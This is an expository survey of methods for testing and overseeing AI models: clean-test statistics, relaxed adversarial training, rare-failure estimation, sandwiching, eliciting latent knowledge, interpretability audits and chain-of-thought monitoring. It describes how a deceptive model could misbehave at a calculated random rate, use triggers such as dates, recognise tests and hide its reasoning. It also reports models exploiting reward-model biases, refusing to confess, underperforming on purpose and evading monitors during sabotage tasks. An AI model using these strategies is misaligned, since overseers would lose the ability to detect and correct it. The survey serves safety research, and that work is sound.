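A developer who can't verify a network can still test it. Testing doesn't require analyzing the network's weights or defining failure numerically, as long as someone can recognize a failure when they see it. If the network passes every test, the strength of that evidence depends on how many tests there were and where the inputs came from.

### Counting clean tests

Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs, and a developer tests it on n inputs drawn independently from the same source. It passes every test with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that fits reasonably well with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

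$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true failure rate p were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would be less than 5%. This is what it means to say that p is below 3/n with 95% confidence.

After $10^4$ clean tests, the limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, or one failure in about 3,300 uses. After $10^8$, the number of random queries that Christiano thought feasible for testing a human overseer, the limit is one in 33 million. A service that answers a billion requests a day could still fail 300,000 times a day after $10^4$ clean tests, and 30 times a day after $10^8$.

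If a single failure would be catastrophic, the developer needs to know the chance that any failure will occur in the next m uses. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* works this out by assuming that every failure rate was equally likely before the tests. After n clean tests, the probability of at least one failure is then

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

With 100 million tests and a billion uses, the chance of at least one failure is 91%. To reduce it to 1%, the developer needs about 100 times as many tests as uses. The assumption behind these figures is pessimistic, since most developers would expect a low failure rate from the start. Fewer tests are also needed if it takes several failures to cause serious harm, as the debate safety case is meant to ensure. With as many uses as tests, the chance of at least one failure is about 50%, but the chance of ten or more is only about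 0.1%.

A similar calculation covers a model that wants to cause harm but can't tell tests from real use. The best it can do is misbehave at random. If it behaves well on each input with probability q, it passes every test and then misbehaves at least once in use with probability

$$q^n(1-q^m)$$

The best choice of q gives the model a 25% chance of success when there are as many tests as uses, and about a 0.4% chance when there are 100 times as many tests as uses.

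### When the inputs change

These limits hold only for inputs from the same source as the tests. Suppose a model that reviews contracts fails whenever a contract mentions a certain new tax. The developer tests it on 10,000 of last year's contracts, none of which mention the tax, and correctly concludes that the failure rate on such contracts is below 0.03%. If the tax appears in a fifth of this year's contracts, the model will fail on a fifth of them.

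A model that fails on one input in a trillion has a 99.99% chance of passing 100 million random tests, but an adversary who finds such an input can send it every time.

A deceptive model might choose its own trigger. The factors of RSA-2048 are an extreme example because nobody can produce them for a test. Hubinger points out that the date would also work. A model trained on web text could behave well until it reads about events later than anything in its training data. The model can check for such triggers more easily than a tester can produce them. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a network can plant behaviour that no feasible amount of testing will find.

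### Training on failures

In adversarial training, people or other models search for inputs on which a model fails, and the developer trains the model on what they find. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) proposes it for settings where one bad action could be catastrophic, so good average performance isn't enough. The AXRP interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) raises the difficulty that often no computer program can determine what counts as a failure. Somebody then has to judge each candidate, and the model learns nothing from failures that the judge misses.

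Searching for failures can also give misleading results. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimizer may find failures too rare to come up in practice, and may miss others because it searches the wrong kind of input or gets stuck. A search also won't find a failure triggered only by the factors of RSA-2048, because no search will produce those factors.

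Christiano proposed making the searcher's job easier by asking for a description of a bad situation instead of an actual input. Hubinger develops this proposal, called relaxed adversarial training. A description such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048" counts as a pseudo-input. Christiano restricted what descriptions could say, because no model could pass a test on "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone". Hubinger instead has the overseer estimate how likely each description, α, is to come true. The model's penalty is then

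$$\max_\alpha\; P(\alpha)\times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid\alpha)$$

Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that the factors will appear in some input during deployment and, after studying the network, a 90% chance that the model would misbehave if they did. The penalty is the product of the two, 0.9%, which the overseer can calculate without factoring the number. Hubinger later proposed combining this penalty with amplification, so that the model learns both to imitate the amplified overseer and to reduce the penalty.

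"Unacceptable" has a narrow meaning here, so honest mistakes and doing nothing useful both count as acceptable. Christiano wants a standard that a model can always meet without its task becoming much harder, and that makes the model satisfactory if its average performance is also high.

#### What the overseer has to know

The second probability in the formula is hard to estimate because the overseer can't run the model on an input that nobody can produce. It has to predict the model's behaviour from the network itself. Hubinger hopes that a trigger can affect the model only if the model can check for it. The overseer would then need to consider only triggers that the model can check for, and an overseer built from copies of the model should be able to identify those too.

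This hope depends on universality. An overseer that lacks some of the model's knowledge may never think of the relevant description, or may think of it and wrongly judge it harmless. Shah's RSA-2048 example showed that even matching the model's knowledge might not be enough. Hubinger concludes that the overseer must know more about the model than the model knows about itself. The overseer would have to know which facts the model uses without stating them, what the model's decisions depend on, and roughly what the model would do in situations nobody can construct.

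The overseer can partly protect itself by assuming that any part of the network it can't understand might be dangerous, and keeping the penalty high. A deceptive model then has to convince the overseer that it is safe, while the searcher only has to raise a reasonable doubt. But a safe model must also convince the overseer, and most networks are opaque. Hubinger therefore thinks the most critical condition is that some competitive model is transparent enough to pass, and that training can find it.

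He also lists cases that remain hard for a cautious overseer:

- A model may be harmless now only because it hasn't thought for long enough about its situation. The overseer has to rule out what the model would do with more time or information.
- To estimate P(α), the overseer needs a good idea of how deployment will differ from training. If the model shares this knowledge, it can choose better moments to misbehave.
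- The overseer consists partly of copies of the model, so a bad model could corrupt its own oversight. Hubinger suggests using an older version that the developer trusts. If it finds a problem, it can search the training history for the point where the problem began, and the developer can retrain from just before that point.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Random tests reveal almost nothing about failure probabilities well below 1/n, because a sample of n inputs will usually contain no such failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center, compared other ways to estimate such small probabilities. They tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of random input. Each method estimated how often a model's first choice of continuation would be a particular unlikely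 token (a word or part of a word), which stood in for a dangerous output. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities. The methods had to approximate these with far less computation, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

One approach was importance sampling. The estimator deliberately draws inputs that are likely to cause the failure, then gives each one less weight to correct for this. For example, if it makes failing inputs 10,000 times as common, each failure counts as one ten-thousandth. Five failures in 500 samples then give an estimate of

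$$\frac{5}{500}\times\frac{1}{10{,}000} = 10^{-6}$$

The other approach works with activations, the numbers inside the network. Its main method splits each activation into a part that makes the target token more likely and a remainder. It then combines each of these parts with every remainder, so 1,000 real activations give a million artificial ones, some of which may produce the token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than this approach, and that both did better than plain random sampling.

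They also say that training a model to lower its estimated failure probability would be a more general kind of adversarial training, because the estimate can include failures even when nobody has found an input that causes them.

A later comparison on the same test problems, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), was less favourable to importance sampling. For the rarest tokens, the method's search often found no input that produced the token and returned an estimate of exactly zero, which is the worst kind of error for a safety decision. Wu and Hilton's scoring had rescaled each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. The activation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

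Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with a set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth survive each of nine stages, the estimate is $0.1^9$, or one in a billion. This method was more accurate than the older activation method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, apart from a near tie on the two-layer model under one measure. When underestimates counted much more, the older method scored better because it mostly overestimated. A safety auditor might prefer it for that reason, but neither method guarantees an upper limit on the probability.

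#### Forecasting from small tests to large deployments

Large deployments can also bring out failures that no small test has shown. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measure the probability that a query produces a given behaviour if one samples the model's answer many times. Two queries can both have produced only refusals so far, while one is much closer to producing a harmful answer. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

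$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-\beta}$$

and fit C and β to the ten riskiest queries in the test set. Suppose the level is 0.01% for one query in 100 and 1% for one in 1,000. The logarithm has halved, so the next two tenfold steps give 10% and about 32%. The developer can then expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include one that works about a third of the time, although no query in the test set came close.

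Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used small sets of queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query in a larger set would be. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all set sizes, 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, using 100,000 different sets of instructions for the model.

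These experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and a service with billions of queries would require more. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which is easy to compute but misses other wordings of the same answer. Like the 3/n limit, the forecasts also assume that queries in deployment come from the same source as the test queries.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of samples needed to measure the risk of a single query. They alter a model's internal activity so that the model is less likely to refuse, sample answers from the altered model, and reweight them as in importance sampling. About 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need 30,000 clean samples just to show that the probability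 was below that level.

Repeated sampling can also make a model look less safe. The model Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Small changes in wording mattered too. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability of a harmful answer from another model, Phi-4, rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst of 25 rewordings, none of which was meant as an attack.

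Importance sampling has a weakness that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. Suppose a model has two ways to fail, each with a probability of one in a million. The altered model makes the first common but reduces the second to one in a billion. Most estimates will then miss the second failure and be half the true value. If the second failure does appear once in a set of 500 samples, that sample is weighted by 1,000, and the estimated probability is 2, which is more than the maximum of 1. The estimate is therefore reliable only if the developer already has some idea of every way the model could fail.

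#### Estimates from the weights alone

The Alignment Research Center wants to calculate failure probabilities from a network's weights, without sampling. Its *ARC progress update* (2025) describes a shift in its research towards the single goal of outperforming random sampling. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* discusses the underlying conjecture that an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate anything at least as well as random sampling can.

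So far the center has achieved this for simple networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that follows an approximate distribution of activations through the layers without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/n to within 30%, using about as much computation as n samples.

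The method depends on the weights being random, and it doesn't track the structure that training creates. *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small models, and the center says that merely matching random sampling on most of the larger ones would be "a major research breakthrough". One of these larger models has 432 parameters, so estimates of this kind for language models are far off.

### Testing the overseer

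Wu and Hilton could count failures automatically because a failure meant that the model produced a particular token. Angell and colleagues used another language model to judge the answers, and they warn that a capable misaligned system could produce harmful answers that the judge doesn't detect. An estimated failure rate of one in a million would then mean only that the judge would object to one answer in a million.

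Sandwiching measures how good the judge is. The developer chooses a subject in which the model knows more than the overseers but less than a group of experts. For example, people with no legal training use debate or amplification to decide whether each of 300 contracts would harm the buyer. Lawyers then score their verdicts but take no part in reaching them. If the lawyers find no mistakes, the overseers' error rate on similar contracts is below 1% with 95% confidence.

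The developer also needs to know how accurate the overseers and the model each are alone. Suppose the overseers are right 60% of the time and the model 80%. If they reach 80% together, the overseers may just be accepting whatever the model says. If they reach 90%, the method is helping the overseers correct some of the model's mistakes.

The developer can also use the experts' scores to test part of Christiano's definition of dominance. Suppose the overseers are 80% confident in each verdict and right 80% of the time. The developer then looks at only the contracts on which the model, asked privately, disagreed with them. If the overseers were right about only 55% of those, the model had useful information that they lacked, so they don't dominate it. But the developer can test only beliefs that the model reports or that someone can read from its network, and dominance must also hold for the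 model's other beliefs.

Sandwiching works only while experts can do better than the model. Nobody can score the overseers on questions that no expert can answer, so the developer has to assume that a method that worked for contracts will also work on them. The assumption is more plausible if the method also worked when the developer trained the model to mislead the overseers, because a model that cooperates in today's experiments may have no reason to hide anything.

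### Models that recognize tests

The 3/n limit assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often recognize when they are being evaluated. The benchmark combines transcripts of safety evaluations that developers currently report with transcripts from real use, and tests whether models can tell them apart. It also measures how easily models recognize each evaluation, so developers can see which of their tests are least convincing.

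Recognizing a test isn't the same as behaving differently because of it. But a developer who can't rule out a change in behaviour has to discount every test that the model recognized. If the model recognizes a share w of n tests, the limit on its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test becomes

$$\frac{3}{n(1-w)}$$

If a model passes 10,000 tests but recognizes 90% of them as tests, only 1,000 count, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. If it recognizes all but ten, the limit is about 26%. These limits also assume that the unrecognized tests are typical of real use, which they may not be.

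The developer also has to find out which tests the model recognized. The model may mention a suspicion in its written reasoning, but it can notice a test without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes between how models represent evaluation awareness internally and whether they state it.

More realistic tests help, but a model with more knowledge of the world than its testers may detect details they overlooked. Hubinger suggests that if an overseer could read the model's estimate of the probability that it is still in training, the developer could use the model only in situations where it can't tell training from deployment. The calculations for random misbehaviour would then apply again, but only if the overseer can read that estimate correctly even when the model has an incentive to hide it.

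## Reading a network's internal knowledge

Two models can recommend the same computer design for different reasons. One may have looked for flaws and found none, while the other found a backdoor and recommends the design because of it. An overseer who sees only the recommendations has the same evidence in both cases, and can dominate the second model only by finding the backdoor independently. Perfect debaters would find it because they can search through every possible flaw. Real debaters can't do that, and repeating the model's search might take as much computation as training the model did. An overseer who can read the results of that search from the network may not have to repeat it.

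### Giving the overseer access

In the practical schemes listed in *Towards formalizing universality*, C trains a neural network on a dataset and then runs it on new inputs. In one scheme, debaters train jointly with C and debate before a human judge. A debater that shares C's weights and activations receives the numbers that represent the backdoor, so it might learn to describe the backdoor without searching for it. The debaters can also cite individual training examples. If C learned about this kind of backdoor from 40 designs that attackers later broke into, a debater can show the judge some of those designs.

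Another scheme uses max-HCH instead of debate. The assistant trains jointly with C, and the overseer can look up entries in the dataset. Alternatively, the people in HCH could use interpretability tools to find out what C represents and relate its behaviour to its training data.

Each kind of access can fail. A debater that receives C's activations still has to learn what they mean. Citing examples works if C's knowledge comes from 40 designs, but not if it comes from a faint pattern across ten million of them. Interpretability tools may overlook the relevant part of the network.

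In one of Hubinger's proposals, the amplified system acts as overseer and inspects the model each time training moves to a new target. The overseer is then at least as strong as any system the model has learned to imitate, although the model may surpass those systems by finding more compact ways to do the same work. Hubinger wants inspections frequent enough to catch deception when it begins, because a deceptive model may start to disguise its reasoning. If detecting deception directly is too hard, the overseer could look for a simpler property that rules it out. One candidate is myopia, which means choosing outputs by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH's answer, rather than by their consequences.

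### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report facts it has learned but people can't see. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor network receives video from a camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

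Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a convincing fake. To predict the video correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the replacement somewhere in its activations. The developer therefore adds a reporter, a second output that uses the same internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People can give the right answers only for situations they understand, so the developer trains the reporter on those and hopes it will also answer honestly in harder cases.

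Two different reporters would fit this training data. A direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. For instance, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond in that representation and reports whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person would conclude from it.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
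|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief swaps in a fake in full view | The swap | No | No |
| The system secretly swaps in a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |

Only the last row distinguishes the reporters, and it can't appear in the training data with the right label, because the people who write the labels would be fooled too. Wrong labels would make training favour the human simulator. If people were fooled in 100 of 10,000 training cases, the simulator would match every label and the direct translator would match only 9,900.

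#### Why better training data may not be enough

Christiano and colleagues try several ways to produce labels that the human simulator would get wrong. In one, a person operates the vault, tampers with the camera and then labels the result. If the operator exploits one of a hundred known software flaws, an observer who thinks of only three others will miss it. Training on the operator's label therefore penalizes a reporter that imitates the observer. But a reporter that checks all hundred flaws would get every label right and still fail if the system used a physical effect that nobody knows about.

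Debate and amplification could help people learn about such effects, but Christiano and colleagues conclude that these methods wouldn't solve the problem even if they worked as intended. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, may give the network some knowledge using far fewer resources than people would need to acquire it through arguments and experiments, even with AI help. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. People using a similar amount of computation would then understand less than the predictor. This challenges Christiano's hope that an overseer only slightly more powerful than C could dominate it.

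People could instead search for the change to their own picture of the world that gives the best predictions, an approach called imitative generalization. But the best picture might not contain anything that corresponds to a diamond, and then they couldn't use it to label the training data.

These counterexamples show only that failure is possible. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible case where it fails, because they want one that still works for systems much more capable than today's. Ordinary training might well produce the direct translator, since translating may be simpler than simulating a person. But they don't think it is obvious which reporter gradient descent would find, so they look for training methods that favour the translator even when a reporter that simulates a person fits the data equally well.

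The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach to the same problem. The approach aims to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will really stay in the vault from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras.

### Sparse features and hidden behaviour

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features, chosen from a large learned collection. Researchers label each feature according to the text that activates it. Thousands of numbers can then be reduced to a short list of labels, such as "AI governance" and "criticism of government". An attribution graph traces how the active features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt.

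Neither tool can show that nothing is missing. The sum is only approximate, so the remainder may contain the fact an overseer needs. Unexplained remainders of the same kind also limit compact proofs. A graph of one prompt may also be little help in understanding the next.

Auditing games test whether such tools help in practice. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other groups try to discover it. In a 2025 game, the model had learned to exploit known biases in a reward model, the network that scores answers during training, and not to admit doing so. Three of four teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without this access failed. This is some evidence for letting overseers consult the training data, though the sample is only four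 teams and one model.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *AuditBench*, with AI in place of human investigators. They trained 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They then trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tools.

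Audits succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. This tool used an auxiliary model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. The method worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, perhaps because those models tended to reproduce similar documents.

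Tools that read or alter activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in particular cases. For one model sceptical of AI regulation, success rose from 1 of 16 audits to 8 of 16. For models that cheated on coding tests, the features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic questions and missed the cheating. Relevant information about a model's internals therefore doesn't help an overseer who can't turn it into the right hypothesis.

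A failed audit is weak evidence of safety at these success rates. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that an audit would find it 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.42}{0.5\times 0.42+0.5}\approx 30\%$$

For the hardest group of models, where the average success rate was 22.2%, it falls to 44%. Real audits would also be harder in some ways. The investigator in AuditBench knew there was something to find, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to detect than ones that emerge during ordinary training.

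AuditBench gives a single investigator access to a model's internals. Debate would add an opponent with the same access, who could point out a feature that the investigator overlooked or misread. Hubinger's proposals include debate with transparency tools, and one could test it on AuditBench's 56 models by giving the tools to both debaters, to the judge, or to nobody.

### Models that describe activations

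An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, they add an activation vector v from the studied model to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

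$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The oracles were trained on about a million examples with known answers. The tasks were answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words before or after the text that produced the activations.

The oracles could then recover some information that didn't appear in the text. In one test, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word but refused to reveal it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, models learned facts about invented people, and the oracle received activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. It correctly answered about 14% of questions about that person for openly available models, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

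When researchers asked the openly available models open-ended questions directly, the models answered over 80% correctly, so the oracle's answers left out most of what the models had learned. Part of the reason may be that the activations didn't hold the facts in a stable form, since the same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

An oracle is a kind of reporter, so it has the vault problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. It would then resemble the human simulator, which answers from what an observer could see. The test with invented people guards against this, because the text contains only a name. But researchers can check the oracle's answers in that test because they already know the right ones. They couldn't do the same for a fact that only the model has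 discovered.

The oracles also make frequent mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train them to express uncertainty, so they often guess. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that fine-tuned oracles can fail to detect particular concepts even when the activations contain the information. If an oracle finds no sign of a backdoor, the model's activations may still contain information about one.

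Oracles might also reveal which tests a model has recognized as tests without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. The researchers ask the question with the options in both orders, because the oracle may favour whichever comes last.

### Words the model is ready to say

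In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the activation h at position t affects the final layer at that position and all later ones, t′. They average this over a thousand prompts:

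$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word or part of a word in its vocabulary. Averaging over prompts separates what the model is generally disposed to output from what it happens to output in one context.

The lens can reveal steps that the model never writes. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. They use the term J-space for the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can express. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations but has a much larger influence on what the model reports.

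To measure that influence, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they tried to replace its choice, for example by changing soccer to rugby. Swapping only the J-space part of the two concepts put the new word in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for an equally large change that swapped everything else about the concepts. Swapping the lens's own word directions worked in 88% of trials. The lens therefore captures much of what determines the model's reports, despite covering little of its activity.

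It also found signs of hidden aims. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In alignment tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", and removing these representations could bring out harmful behaviour that otherwise stayed hidden. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model, so outside researchers can try it.

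A model can use a fact that never appears in the lens. In one experiment, the model read a passage that called for a past-tense verb. When it was asked to name the tense, "past" appeared in its J-space as it read. It also chose the right tense when asked only for the next word, but "past" never appeared there. A fact's absence from the lens is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the fact or isn't acting on it.

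According to Anthropic, language models do most things without using the J-space, including recalling simple facts and speaking fluently. When researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still held normal conversations but lost its more complex reasoning. The lens might reveal a model's plan to insert a backdoor, but miss a backdoor that the model inserts by habit whenever a certain customer's name appears. The lens also works mainly for concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

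### Reading the written reasoning

A person or another model can read a model's chain of thought without interpreting any activations, so monitoring it takes few enough resources to apply to every task. But the text can mislead, because a model may leave out its real reasons. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

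OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast reports a score of 60.9% for this control, up from 16.1% for Sol. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

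These results come mostly from tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do, not what it usually does. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It takes this as a sign that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since Astra would have to write down its steps on harder tasks.

OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Better behaviour could explain the drop, but if the monitor relied on the chain of thought, so could less revealing reasoning. To separate these explanations, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the chain of thought, such as the model's actions or activations. OpenAI concludes that auditing has to go beyond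 reading the chain of thought.

Changes in network design could make written reasoning even less informative. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra's own legibility than that other companies might follow Astra and extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

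## Experiments on splitting tasks into parts

An overseer who can't read a fact out of a network might still work it out by splitting the question into parts that copies of a model can answer. Researchers have tested this approach since 2018, first with toy programs, then with people, and more recently with large language models.

A model that reads a 300-page contract one page at a time, instead of all at once, may find more of the harmful clauses, which is a gain in accuracy. A person may also be able to check its work in an afternoon, because each finding refers to a single page. But the person still may not know everything a stronger model knows about the contract. The stronger model might recognize an innocent-looking clause as dangerous because it resembles clauses in thousands of court cases, and reading page by page would not reveal that. Universality requires the overseer to know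 what the stronger model knows, whereas most experiments on splitting tasks measure accuracy.

### Amplification on five toy problems

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues trained a transformer, X, on five kinds of puzzle: repeatedly shuffling items, evaluating chains of definitions, finding labels in groups of connected points, finding shortest routes through a network, and adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*.

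The program H, which stood in for a person, had a fixed rule for splitting each kind of question. To add up the values for a pattern, it replaced the first star with 0, then with 1, asked X for both totals and added them. For shortest routes, H improved a guess by asking X for the first step, getting an alternative, and keeping whichever was closer to the destination according to X. H could also ask basic questions about the puzzle, such as the function's value at a single point, and always received the right answer.

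X and a second model that imitated H produced the answers that X trained on, and X never saw an answer key. Even the decision to move on to larger puzzles depended only on whether X could predict 85% of the answers in its own training data.

X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as the same kind of network trained on correct answers, though it needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Direct training used tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, depending on the task. Accuracy fell somewhat at each level. On the shuffling task, X was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. That system was a little less accurate than X had been on the easier subquestions, because it needed several correct subanswers at once.

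The experiment showed that a model can learn from its own amplified answers without its early mistakes ruining the training. It couldn't test universality, because H already had a complete method for every task. If the subanswers were right, H's rule gave the right result or moved closer to it, and H's questions could reach every source of knowledge X had. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

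### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought studied whether a group of people can do complex work if each person sees only a small part of it. In one experiment (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotes, and a second expert added quotes meant to rebut them. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The group accepted a claim only if every step seemed valid.

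Ought wrote 51 claims and collected 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim guessed correctly on 20 of the 51. When they also saw quotes, the group accepted 9 of 25 true claims and 2 of 26 false ones. When they saw subclaims as well, the group accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, which is 69% accuracy.

Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data. The best rule for the larger arguments took almost the lowest estimate for each step and accepted anything above 23%. A more ordinary rule, which required the 25th percentile of the estimates to be at least 50%, was right only 59% of the time. Judges disagreed widely about individual steps, and the results didn't show that adding subclaims helped.

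Under the ordinary rule, the group accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. For example, one false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Several remarks in the review made this clear, but no short quote did, and the second expert could reply only with quotes. True claims failed for a similar reason, since two paragraphs might convey that a film was good or innovative although no single sentence did.

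This experiment comes closer to testing universality than the 2018 one, because the experts had read something that the judges hadn't. Even with the best rule, the judges recovered fewer than half of the true claims. The conditions were favourable in one way, since the experts worked for Ought and picked claims that suited short arguments. But a two-level argument is much smaller than the trees assumed in amplification, and Ought expected larger trees to help.

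### Summarizing whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) split up book summarization, a task that people find slow to judge. A program cut a novel into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarized each one. The model then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. Its input also included earlier summaries from the same level, for context.

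OpenAI asked people to write sample summaries and compare pairs of the model's attempts. They could do this without reading the book, because they judged each summary only against the text it condensed. The same kind of data from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per data point. Splitting the task also made mistakes easier to trace, since a reader could follow a doubtful statement down the tree of summaries to the original passage.

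For the final test, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, scores that some human summaries also received. The model's summaries often read like lists of events and were, on average, significantly worse than the human ones.

Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single level, because mistakes at each level carried over to the next. A summary could condense its input well and still be wrong about the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. An overseer who relied on that summary would lack information available to a model that had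 read the chapter.

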